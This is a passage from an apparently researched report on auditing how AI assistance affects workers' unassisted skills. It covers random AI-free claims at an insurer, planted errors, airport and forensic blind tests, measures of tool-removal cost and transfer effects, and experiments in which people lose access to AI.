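The home insurer has no annual exam, but it could withhold the AI's draft from a small random share of incoming claims and have handlers decide those claims without it. Random selection should make these claims about as difficult as the rest. The difference between the assisted and unassisted results is the tool-removal cost, and the trend in the unassisted results tests the fallback claim.

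Suppose 40 handlers decide 50,000 claims a year and the AI is off for one in every hundred. That gives 500 unassisted decisions. If handlers get about 70 percent right, the standard error is roughly two percentage points, or somewhat more if handlers differ a lot in ability. Marking takes the most work, because real claims don't come with correct answers. Experts would have to judge all 500, along with a sample of assisted decisions, without knowing which had been assisted.

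There is little direct evidence on how this works as a routine audit. METR's trial with software developers used the same method to measure speed, but selective refusal distorted the results. In a Polish colonoscopy study, doctors still did some examinations without AI after it was introduced, so researchers could compare their unassisted results from before and after.

Handlers will notice at once that the AI's draft is missing, so the insurer can hide only the timing of the audit. Unpredictable timing stops them from preparing or saving easy work for that day, as they could with a monthly AI-free session. Some handlers may take unusual care over a claim without a draft. Others may leave it until the AI returns, pass it to a colleague or paste it into a chatbot. The insurer should therefore keep each selected claim with the same handler, block other AI tools, and count every selected claim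 in the results, including unfinished ones.

The main ethical problem is that customers suffer from the mistakes the audit causes. If handlers get 90 percent of claims right with the AI and 70 percent without it, switching it off for 500 claims a year produces about 100 extra wrong decisions. The insurer could prevent most of these by having the handler record a decision before seeing the AI's draft, then sending any disagreement to a senior colleague before the customer is told. But handlers who know about this second check may be less careful. A simulation is better where a mistake could kill someone before anyone could correct it.

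### Planting errors in the AI's drafts

The insurer could also test the checking claim during ordinary work, by planting errors in some of the drafts that handlers review each day. Unlike a separate checking test, this shows how carefully handlers check when they are busy and nobody has told them to look for errors.

Software engineers have a name for a similar technique, error seeding, which the IBM computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed in the 1970s. They insert known bugs into a program and use the share that testers find to estimate how many genuine bugs remain. If testers find s of S planted errors and also n genuine ones, the estimated total number of genuine errors is

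N = n × S / s.

Suppose the insurer plants 60 errors in a month and the handlers catch 10 of them. In the same month they also correct 20 of the AI's own errors. If both kinds are equally easy to spot, the AI made about 120 errors and the handlers missed 100 of them. Planted errors that are too easy to spot make human checking look better than it is. If the planted errors had been easier and the handlers had caught 20 of them, the estimate would fall to 60 genuine errors, with 40 missed.

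Handlers may also learn to recognize the planted errors, especially if the insurer reuses them or if the inserted sentences don't sound like the AI. Online labour platforms have the same problem with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers that they often mix in to check the quality of people's work. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, showed that workers who pool information can identify these questions, because the stock is limited and the same ones keep appearing. Handlers could do the same without software, just by talking to each other.

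A planted error that nobody catches may reach a customer, so the insurer needs an automatic block that holds each altered draft after the handler approves it and restores the correct version before anything goes out. The insurer should also keep a record, outside the claims department, of every alteration. A handler who notices something strange may assume it is a test and not report it, even when the AI has developed a genuine fault. Handlers should therefore be required to report anything strange, even if they suspect a test.

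Secret tests can do lasting damage if the people being tested haven't agreed to them. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code changes to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system, without asking permission, to see whether reviewers would notice. When the maintainers found out, they were furious about the waste of their time, and in 2021 a senior maintainer banned contributions from the whole university. The researchers apologized and withdrew their paper. An employer can avoid the worst of this by telling staff that some drafts will contain planted errors, without saying which or when. The warning will probably make people more alert, which inflates the result a little but is hardly a bad thing.

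### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have planted errors in ordinary work for decades. Threat image projection software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who raises the alarm sees a message that the threat was false, and one who lets the bag through sees a message that they missed it. The system can collect many results from each screener over time without anyone having to smuggle a weapon into the queue.

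Testing screeners with false images measures only how well they spot threats on a screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including hand searches, so a screener could do well on the false images while the checkpoint failed. Similarly, an insurer that tested whether handlers catch errors in drafts would be wrong to conclude from this that its whole claims process was sound.

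Another difficulty is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners. Screeners see false threats far more often than real bombs, so their hit rate on false threats probably overstates how well they would detect a real one. The insurer will have this problem as its AI gets better. If the AI makes one error in a thousand drafts and the insurer plants one in twenty, the insurer will learn little about how people check when errors are rare. But frequent planted errors may keep people in the habit of looking, which could matter more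 than an accurate measurement.

Screeners can sometimes recognize a false image because it looks pasted on or because they have seen it before. The immediate feedback is useful for training, but it also makes the images easier to learn, so an audit would work better with delayed feedback and new images. If managers use the results to rate individual screeners, which the system makes easy, the audit becomes high-stakes and screeners have a reason to study the images.

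The message that a threat is false also keeps a test from setting off a real emergency response. In April 2006 a screener in Atlanta spotted what looked like a bomb, but the software failed to display the message that it was a test. CNN reported that officials cleared the security area for two hours while they searched for the device.

### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories regularly test their analysts with samples whose correct results are known. In most tests the analysts know they are being tested, so they can take extra time or ask colleagues for help. In a blind test the sample arrives disguised as evidence from an ordinary case, so the test measures the laboratory's routine performance, from receiving the evidence to issuing the final report.

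The Houston Forensic Science Center, which handles evidence for the city's police, runs one of the largest blind testing programmes. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundley, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the centre's quality staff submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018, in fields that included drugs, firearms and fingerprints. Analysts completed 901 of them and identified only 51, about 6 percent, as tests. An organization can therefore hide test cases from experienced professionals if it puts in enough work.

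Much of the work goes into making the test case convincing. A forensic analyst might suspect a test if the packaging is unusually neat, the handwriting is familiar or the fingerprints are too clear. Quality staff therefore have to study how evidence reaches each section of the lab and imitate it, usually with help from the police. An insurer could similarly invent a customer, photograph a staged leak and submit the claim through its own website. Staged claims cost more than planted errors, but the insurer knows the right answer and no real customer suffers if the handler gets it wrong. A staged claim tests the whole process when the AI is on and the fallback when it is off.

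The risks come from a fake case having real effects. A laboratory must keep a volunteer's fingerprints or DNA from entering a police database as crime evidence, and blind samples also take analysts' time away from real cases. The insurer would have to stop its system from paying the invented customer, sending out a plumber or reporting a suspected fraud. It should also tell staff that the programme exists, because people may accept occasional deception from their employer more readily when they know about it in advance and the purpose is to test the system rather than catch individuals.

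### Flying without the automation

Airline pilots are the closest parallel to people who supervise an AI and may have to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They graded the pilots' flying and asked them what they were thinking about while they flew.

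The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight also tended to do worse on these tasks. The researchers tested each pilot at roughly one point in time, so the results can't show how much anyone had declined. But they suggest that an audit limited to the visible, physical part of a job could miss the skills most at risk. The insurer's handlers might still write a good decision letter while struggling to work out what caused the damage.

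Simulators can test how pilots handle emergencies without endangering passengers, but pilots know they are being watched and probably expect something to go wrong. Records of manual flying on ordinary flights would be closer to an embedded audit, but they are biased because pilots who choose when to switch off the autopilot can wait for good weather and a quiet airport. Assigning manual flying at random would remove that bias, but an airline could not reasonably require it in a storm.

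A simulator test can also become predictable. In an earlier experiment, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave airline pilots emergencies they had practised, including a stall and an engine failure. When an emergency came in the same way as in training, the pilots responded much as their procedures required. When it came unexpectedly, their responses varied far more and were often less appropriate. Pilots can pass the familiar version partly because they know what is about to happen. Similarly, if an insurer holds its outage drill every March with the same sort of burst pipe, the results may overstate how well its handlers would cope with an unexpected outage.

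## Comparing assisted and unassisted gains

The insurer gets average scores for handlers working with and without the AI, whether it runs a separate test or switches the AI off for a few claims a week. It then has to choose which averages to compare, because one comparison shows what the AI contributes and another shows how a year of using it affected the handlers. The second comparison needs far more people.

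### Three measures

Trattner defines tool-removal cost as an average difference at one date, which in simplified notation is

tool-removal cost = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

Y(1) is a person's score on a task with the AI, Y(0) is the same person's score on the same task without it, and E is the average over people and tasks. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so the auditor never sees both scores. The auditor therefore randomly assigns which tasks each person does with the AI, keeps everything else the same, and compares the average scores with and without it.

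A study that Trattner uses as an illustration shows why the order of assisted and unassisted tests has to be random. In it, 552 American adults practised checking health claims, most of them with an AI assistant. The AI users then judged four claims with the assistant, followed by four without it. They were 19 or 28 percentage points more accurate with the assistant, depending on which version they had. But because they all used the assistant first, fatigue or something they picked up from the earlier claims could have affected the difference, and Trattner does not accept it as an estimate of tool-removal cost.

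The transfer effect compares people with different histories on a later test that everyone takes without AI:

transfer effect = E[Y(c) − Y(k)],

where c is practice with AI and k is the named alternative. The two sides must have the same kinds of people, tasks, delay and access regime. In Trattner's made-up example, people later get 70 percent right after practising with AI, 70 percent after practising alone and 60 percent after no practice. The transfer effect of AI practice is then zero relative to practising alone and +10 points relative to not practising. A negative transfer effect does not show that anyone got worse, since both groups may have improved.

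The inflated share is the part of the assisted gain that does not appear in unassisted performance:

inflated share = 1 − (unassisted gain ÷ assisted gain).

These measures fit together neatly if the organization has a baseline from before the AI arrived. Everyone worked without AI then, so there is only one starting score, B. If handlers later score A with the AI and U without it,

A − B = (U − B) + (A − U).

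The assisted gain is the unassisted gain plus the drop in performance when the tool is removed, so the inflated share is that drop divided by the assisted gain.

This comparison works only if the tasks are comparable and the same people mark them in the same way. If A comes from the insurer's monthly quality score and U from an audit, A − U also includes every other difference between the two measures. If handlers already had an older AI at the baseline, there are two starting scores, one assisted and one unassisted. The assisted gain is then the unassisted gain plus the change in A − U.

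### A worked example

Suppose the insurer gives the AI to one claims unit but not to a similar one, and tests both before rollout and a year later. The figures below are in standard deviations from each unit's starting average.

| Group and condition | Before rollout | A year later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unit, working with the AI | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AI unit, working without it | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
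| Comparison unit, no AI | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The tool-removal cost is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 SD, and the inflated share is 0.55 ÷ 0.60, or 92 percent. A manager who presented the 0.60 SD as an improvement in the handlers' own ability would overstate that improvement twelvefold. Even so, the handlers are slightly better on their own than they were a year ago.

The AI unit, however, gained 0.10 SD less than the comparison unit, which improved by 0.15 SD, perhaps just from another year's experience. If the two units were alike, −0.10 SD is the transfer effect of a year of AI-assisted work relative to a year of ordinary work. If the insurer chose the units for convenience, the difference could also come from a change of manager or an easier run of claims in one of them.

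The inflated share therefore measures how badly the assisted score would mislead someone who used it to judge unassisted ability, not how much harm the AI does. If a new version of the AI raised the assisted gain to 0.80 SD and the handlers did not change, the share would rise to 94 percent. To find out whether the AI is harming skills, the insurer has to check the unassisted gain and the transfer effect.

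### How many people it takes

Suppose the insurer tests 200 different people for each average in the example. In SD units, an average of n people has a standard error of 1/√n. The starting score cancels out of the gap between the assisted and unassisted gains, so the gap depends on only two averages and has a standard error of √(2/200) = 0.10. The gap of 0.55 is more than five times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real.

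The shortfall of 0.10 is calculated from four averages, two for each unit, so its standard error is √(4/200) = 0.14 and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.38 to +0.18. After marking a thousand tests, the insurer would know that the AI helps a great deal while it is on, but not whether a year of using it had helped or hindered the handlers.

The estimated inflated share of 92 percent is also imprecise. With these samples, its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 60 to 130 percent. A share above 100 percent means that unassisted performance fell. Like the ratios of state gains to NAEP gains, the share becomes unstable when its denominator is small, so the insurer should always report the two gains beside it.

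Researchers usually want a study to have 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they suppose. For that, the standard error can be no more than the effect divided by 2.8. If d is the shortfall and every average comes from different people, the number needed in each group at each date is

n = 4 × (2.8/d)².

Testing the same people twice is more efficient, because differences between people that persist from one test to the next cancel out. If the two scores have a correlation of r, the number needed in each group is

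n = 4 × (1 − r) × (2.8/d)².

| Shortfall to detect | Different people each time, per group and date | Same people retested (r = 0.7), per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 3,100 | 940 |
| 0.20 SD | 780 | 240 |
| 0.50 SD | 130 | 38 |

A company with 40 handlers in each of two units could therefore detect a shortfall of about half an SD, five times the shortfall in the example. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes a correlation of 0.7 between tests, which short tests won't reach. Suppose handlers' true success rates average 70 percent, with an SD of 10 points. Two six-case tests of the same handlers would have a correlation of only about 0.23, because luck with the cases would affect scores much more than differences in skill would. To reach 0.7, each handler would have to decide about 47 cases in each test.

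Audits at most firms are therefore unlikely to detect small transfer effects, but they can still be useful in other ways. If forty handlers decide six cases each, their average success rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 70 percent from the 80 percent that the insurer's fallback claim requires. Retesting the same handlers on six new cases would reliably detect a fall of about 11 points. With 60 cases per handler in each test, it would detect a fall of about 4 points, but each test would take each handler five hours. Several insurers could also pool their results if they agreed on the cases.

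Trattner warns firms against treating the lack of a significant shortfall as proof that the AI does no harm to skills, and recommends an equivalence test instead. Before collecting any data, the researcher states the smallest difference that would matter, then claims equivalence only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside that margin. In the worked example, the interval runs from −0.33 to +0.13, so even a margin of 0.30 SD would be too narrow. To show that the effect is smaller than 0.10 SD, the insurer would need about 3,400 people per group and date, even if the true effect were zero.

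The health-claims study had this difficulty. About eight days after practising, 474 of its participants judged 16 new claims without the assistant. The researchers compared people who had seen the AI's verdict first with people who had seen the evidence first. They found no significant difference, but also couldn't show that the groups were within five percentage points of each other.

### Putting both gains on one scale

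The simplest way to put both gains on the same scale is to use the same cases and marking scheme with and without the AI. If the insurer has to compare two different measures, it can convert both gains to standard deviations (SD), but it must then choose which SD to use. The choice matters because AI tends to make people's work more alike, which narrows the spread of scores. Suppose handlers' scores had an SD of 10 points before rollout and have an SD of 5 points when they use the AI. An assisted gain of 6 points is 0.60 SD on the old spread and 1.20 SD on the new one. Using the pre-rollout SD for both gains prevents the narrower spread from inflating the assisted gain.

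The share of people who reach a pass mark is a poor measure of change because it depends on where the mark is. If everyone improves by 0.10 SD, the pass rate rises by 4 percentage points if half of them passed before, but by only about 1 point if 5 percent did. An insurer that counted the handlers who got 80 percent of cases right could therefore find different trends on two tests even if the handlers improved equally on both.

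Even comparing gains in SD units assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Going from 50 to 60 percent may take much less improvement than going from 85 to 95. Ho and Haertel (2006), in *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples*, propose statistics that depend only on the order of scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change them. One is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later test outscores a randomly chosen person from the earlier one, which is 50 percent when there is no change. If scores follow the normal curve, the assisted gain of 0.60 SD becomes 66 percent, and the unassisted gain of 0.05 SD becomes 51 percent. Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, used this approach to compare state and NAEP trends in 26 states.

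Ranks don't help when a test is too easy. Suppose six cases in ten are so simple that every handler gets them right before and after rollout. On the other four, unassisted accuracy falls from 50 to 30 percent. Overall accuracy falls only from 80 to 72 percent, which understates the 20-point loss on the cases that require skill. An easy test also limits the assisted gain it can measure. If the AI gets all ten cases right, a better AI can't score higher, and the insurer will underestimate both the tool-removal cost and the inflated share.

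### Turnover and regression to the mean

A group's average can change because its membership has changed. Suppose 30 handlers can decide 60 percent of cases correctly and ten veterans can decide 80 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If the veterans retire and are replaced by ten new hires who can decide 50 percent, the average falls to 57.5 percent, although no individual has lost any skill.

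The insurer should report this result both for the 30 who stayed and for the whole department. The average for those who stayed hasn't changed, so there is no evidence of deskilling. But the department is less able to work without the AI, and the fallback claim is about the department. Assisted scores may not reveal this problem, since new hires with a good AI can produce much the same work as veterans.

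Turnover also means that retesting requires larger groups at the start. If four people in five are still there for the second test, the insurer has to start with 25 percent more people than it needs, or about 1,180 per group instead of 940. Trattner adds that similar dropout rates in two groups don't make the remaining people comparable, because different kinds of people may have left each group.

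Regression to the mean can make scores rise without any real improvement. Someone with a very low score was probably a little unlucky as well as weak, and will tend to do better next time. If two tests have a correlation of 0.7, people who score 1 SD below average on the first will on average score 0.7 SD below average on the second, an apparent gain of 0.3 SD.

This matters if the insurer gives the AI first to the handlers who did worst at the baseline, as a sensible manager might. In the worked example, adding 0.30 SD to both of the AI unit's gains would raise the assisted gain to 0.90 and the unassisted gain to 0.35. The tool-removal cost would still be 0.55, but the inflated share would fall from 92 to 61 percent, and the shortfall of 0.10 would become an apparent advantage of 0.20. The insurer would conclude that the AI was teaching its weakest handlers. It can avoid this by assigning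 early access at random, or by using one set of results to choose people and a separate set as their baseline.

The same thing happens to whole organizations over successive audits. If chance makes one year's score too high, the gain leading up to that year looks too large and the next one too small. An earlier version of the analysis by Reardon and colleagues allowed for this pattern in school test trends. An insurer that retrains its staff after one bad audit and sees the score recover may be crediting the training for a recovery that was due to chance.

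### How reliable a difference is

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences rather than chance. A difference between two scores is usually less reliable than either score, because it contains the errors of both. For two tests with equal spread, the standard formula is

reliability of the difference = (ρ − r) / (1 − r),

where ρ is the average reliability of the two tests and r is the correlation between them. If each test has a respectable reliability of 0.80 and the correlation is 0.70, the difference has a reliability of only 0.33. Two-thirds of the variation in how much individual handlers appear to have gained or lost would be chance. A manager who picked out the ten handlers with the biggest apparent losses would mostly be picking unlucky ones.

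This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a high correlation between tests was an advantage. A high correlation means that people kept roughly the same order, so they must have changed by similar amounts. This makes the average change easy to measure but leaves few real differences between individuals to find. If every handler lost exactly five points, for example, an audit could measure the average loss very well, but any differences it found between handlers' losses would be noise. Poor reliability is therefore a reason not to rank handlers by their losses, but it doesn't make the average less trustworthy.

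Trends for whole states have a similar weakness. reardon and colleagues calculated the reliability of a two-year trend as

true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance),

where the true variance measures how much states' real trends differ. For NAEP since 2015, the reliability was 0.45. States' real trends typically differed from the average by about 0.04 SD, while the typical error in a state's measured trend was 0.047 SD. More than half of the variation between states' NAEP trends was therefore noise, mainly because NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade.

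State exams test nearly every pupil, and the researchers put the reliability of the exams' trends at 0.99 when they counted only errors from sampling and from estimating average scores. That figure leaves out errors from the linking items. If those items become easier or harder for some irrelevant reason, testing more pupils does not reduce the resulting error.

States don't publish the size of this linking error, so the researchers estimated it by comparing grades within the same state. Trends varied much more from grade to grade on state exams than on NAEP, and the researchers attributed the excess to linking error. When they accounted for this error, the reliability of state trends fell to between 0.49 and 0.61. The estimated correlation between the true state and NAEP trends rose from 0.58 to between 0.74 and 0.83, so noise had caused some of the apparent disagreement between the two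 tests.

These figures imply that the gap between state and NAEP trends for one state, subject and grade has a standard error of about 0.075 SD, which is larger than the average gap of 0.05 SD. The average is reliable because it comes from 628 pairs of trends, but a gap of 0.05 SD in a single state is weak evidence of inflation there.

The insurer faces the equivalent of linking error when a new set of cases is harder or easier than the last. Giving both units the same cases removes most of this error from the transfer effect, because a hard set lowers both averages. A comparison unit is therefore worth having even when it is too small to detect a modest shortfall.

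An organization with many branches can also learn from an inflated measure if it knows how far to discount it. One method is shrinkage, which pulls each noisy result towards the overall average. If branch trends have a reliability of 0.45 and one branch's trend is 0.20 SD below average, the best estimate of its true trend is about 0.09 SD below average. The researchers used a version of this to estimate NAEP trends from state exams. Taking a state's exam trend at face value gave a typical error of 0.087 SD. Correcting for the average gap and shrinking the result reduced the error to 0.033, lower than the 0.047 from NAEP's own measurement, and combining both tests reduced it to 0.027. When they predicted years left out of the model, the method did well for 2022–24 but slightly worse than NAEP itself for the two earlier periods.

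### Comparing the team with the AI alone

Nothing so far shows how much of the assisted result comes from the handlers. Trattner points out that tool-removal cost can't show whether people using a tool do better than the tool alone. To find out, the insurer needs an AI-alone arm, in which the AI decides the same cases with nobody correcting it and the same experts mark the results.

In the worked example, handlers using the AI scored 0.60 SD above their old baseline. If the AI alone scores 0.40 SD above that baseline, the handlers add 0.20 SD. If it scores 0.70 SD above, their changes lower the score by 0.10 SD. In either case, the handlers' score drops by 0.55 SD when the AI is removed.

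The AI-alone arm becomes more important when the AI changes. Suppose that in the second year the assisted score rises from 0.60 to 0.75, while the AI-alone score rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The AI has gained 0.30 but the team only 0.15, so the handlers' contribution has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.05. They may have become less careful, or the new model may have left them fewer mistakes to correct. The insurer can find out by saving some of the old model's drafts and having handlers check a few each year, since the errors in those drafts stay the same and any change in the results would come from the handlers.

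Experiments suggest that people often add less than organizations assume. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone.

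The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 SD. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 SD worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. People identified 81 percent of birds correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI. They spotted only 55 percent of fake hotel reviews alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73 percent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, though they did not test this.

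If that is right, an insurer's handlers who lose skill will also become worse at knowing which drafts to change. The average loss of 0.23 SD probably exaggerates the problem a little. When people and AI are about equally good, the higher scorer in an experiment is often the one that got lucky, so the combination is compared with a slightly inflated benchmark. About 85 percent of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. On tasks such as writing, the combination did 0.19 SD better than the better of the two, although that could have been chance.

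Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but studies of newer kinds have found similar results. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 SD. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 SD below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so individual figures may contain errors, but it is reassuring that two almost entirely separate sets of studies agree. An organization can expect assisted scores to beat its old baseline, but this isn't evidence that its people are contributing much.

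Averages also hide large differences between people. *CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired 93 American freelancers at random with one of five AI agents, on tasks from the freelancers' own occupations. It also tested some of the agents alone on the same 165 tasks. To estimate how good each person was at working with AI, it modelled each of the 386 team scores as the agent's skill plus the person's skill plus noise. Teams with a worker from the top quarter beat the agent alone in 74 percent of comparisons, compared with 27 percent for the bottom quarter.

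Part of that contrast is circular because, as Riva and colleagues note, the skill estimates came from the same outcomes. A worker who got lucky would both enter the top quarter and win more comparisons. AI systems did the grading, although their scores agreed fairly well with official ones (a correlation of 0.72). Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the best collaborators were also the most able on their own.

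The ranking of the agents does not depend on sorting the workers. Three of them ran both alone and with people, and their order reversed between the two settings. Gemini CLI was best alone and worst with people, and Claude Code did the reverse. Their solo scores differed by only about two points out of 100, so the reversal may not be robust. Still, it is a reason for the insurer to test any new AI both alone and with the insurer's own handlers, using the same cases. Once the audit cases exist, running the AI on them costs very little, and most of the extra expense is in the marking.

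## Experiments that take the AI away

An employer needs hundreds of people and a year or more to measure how AI-assisted work affects unassisted skill. Researchers have looked for the same effect in smaller experiments, giving people AI for minutes or hours, taking it away, and testing them alongside people who never had it. In several, the AI users did worse on their own, but in others they did as well or better. The results seem to depend largely on whether people used the AI to get answers or to understand the material.

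### Two AI tutors in a Turkish school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two AI mathematics tutors on nearly a thousand high-school pupils. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam without a computer. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both parts counted towards pupils' grades. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

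Pupils with only books and notes got 28 percent of the practice marks. Those with GPT Base scored 14 percentage points higher, and those with GPT Tutor scored 36 points higher. On the exam, the pupils who had practised with only books and notes got 32 percent. Those who had used GPT Base scored 5 points lower, a drop of 17 percent or about 0.2 SD. Those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the books-and-notes group.

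The hint-giving tutor therefore avoided the harm, but none of its very large practice gain appeared on the exam. A school that judged pupils by their practice marks would have overestimated the pupils who used this tutor the most.

GPT Base also often got the maths wrong, so it might have harmed pupils by teaching them mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51 percent of the time. Its logical errors, the more common kind, sharply lowered practice marks but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. The message pupils sent most often was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that the main cause of the harm was pupils using the AI as a crutch.

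Pupils didn't notice the effect on their learning. The GPT Base group did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and the GPT Tutor group thought they had done significantly better than they would have otherwise. So an organization can't replace an audit by asking its staff whether AI has affected their skills.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three short experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the largest, 667 people first solved three easy fraction problems. They then worked through 11 harder ones, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers, so they could get a solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The people who had used it solved 71 percent of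 these, compared with 77 percent in the control group, a difference of 0.20 SD.

The other two experiments produced larger gaps. In a similar test with fractions, AI users solved 57 percent of the final problems and the control group solved 74 percent. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The check removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which probably exaggerated the difference. The third experiment used reading comprehension and tested people beforehand, which avoided this problem. AI users answered 76 percent of the final questions correctly, compared with 89 percent in the control group.

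Participants could also skip problems. Their pay did not depend on whether their answers were right, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. In the reading experiment, AI users skipped 8 percent of the final questions and the control group skipped 1 percent. The figures were 20 and 11 percent in the smaller fractions experiment. In the larger one they were 10 and 7 percent, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

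Skipping explains part of the drop in scores, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. If the AI users had skipped no more often than the control group, and had solved the extra problems at the same rate as those they attempted, the gap in solved problems would have been about two-fifths smaller in each experiment. The rest of the gap could come from less practice, or from people trying less hard without skipping.

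Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might make people give up. Someone who has just received answers in seconds may find a minute's work unusually slow, and someone who hasn't struggled with a problem doesn't learn that they could have solved it. In either case, auditors could conclude that people have lost skill when they have lost patience.

The researchers asked people in the larger fractions experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61 percent who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own, while the 27 percent who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. This fits the school results, but people chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 percent, well above the control group, although both groups had worked alone. Those 37 were probably more skilled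 or motivated to begin with, and similar differences may explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

### Learning new skills at work

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied something closer to ordinary work than fractions. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. The researchers gave them up to 35 minutes and told them to work as fast as they could. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

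The AI group scored about 50 percent on the quiz and the control group 67 percent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying if programmers are expected to check AI-written code. The AI group was not significantly faster, since some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

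Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they worked. The four people who delegated all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent. The four who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24 percent. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, almost the same as the control group. The two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86 percent. Because the groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, these figures are more useful for describing the sessions than for estimating the effect of each method.

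The researchers had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In their first trial run, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work alone used AI, and about 25 percent still did after a stricter warning. They then switched to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens. Workplace auditors have less reason to expect cheating when little depends on the result, but many of these participants ignored the rule even though they were supposed to be helping with research.

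In a larger experiment, AI improved people's work without any sign of lasting harm or benefit. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group data-science tasks outside their usual skills. One group received ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group received similar training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Each person attempted two of three 90-minute tasks. The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction.

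Afterwards, the researchers asked technical questions that the consultants had to answer without ChatGPT, and found no evidence that either group did better. The control group may have learned nothing from the work, so this result doesn't show that ChatGPT stopped people learning. According to BCG (2024), people who had done the coding task scored no higher on a coding question than people who hadn't. Nobody had told the consultants there would be a test. The experiment also lost many participants. It involved 986 consultants, but the paper gives a sample of 573 and only 487 people submitted work.

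Still, someone who saw only the coding scores might have wrongly concluded that these consultants had become programmers. After three hours of successful use, the ChatGPT group had also become worse than the control group at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve.

### Do assisted scores predict unassisted ones?

An organization might hope to estimate people's ability from their AI-assisted work instead of testing them without AI. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles to see how accurate such estimates are. In each puzzle, people used five clues to put six objects in order. They had two attempts, and after the first they learned how many objects were in the right place but not which ones. They saw the solution after every puzzle, so they could improve with practice.

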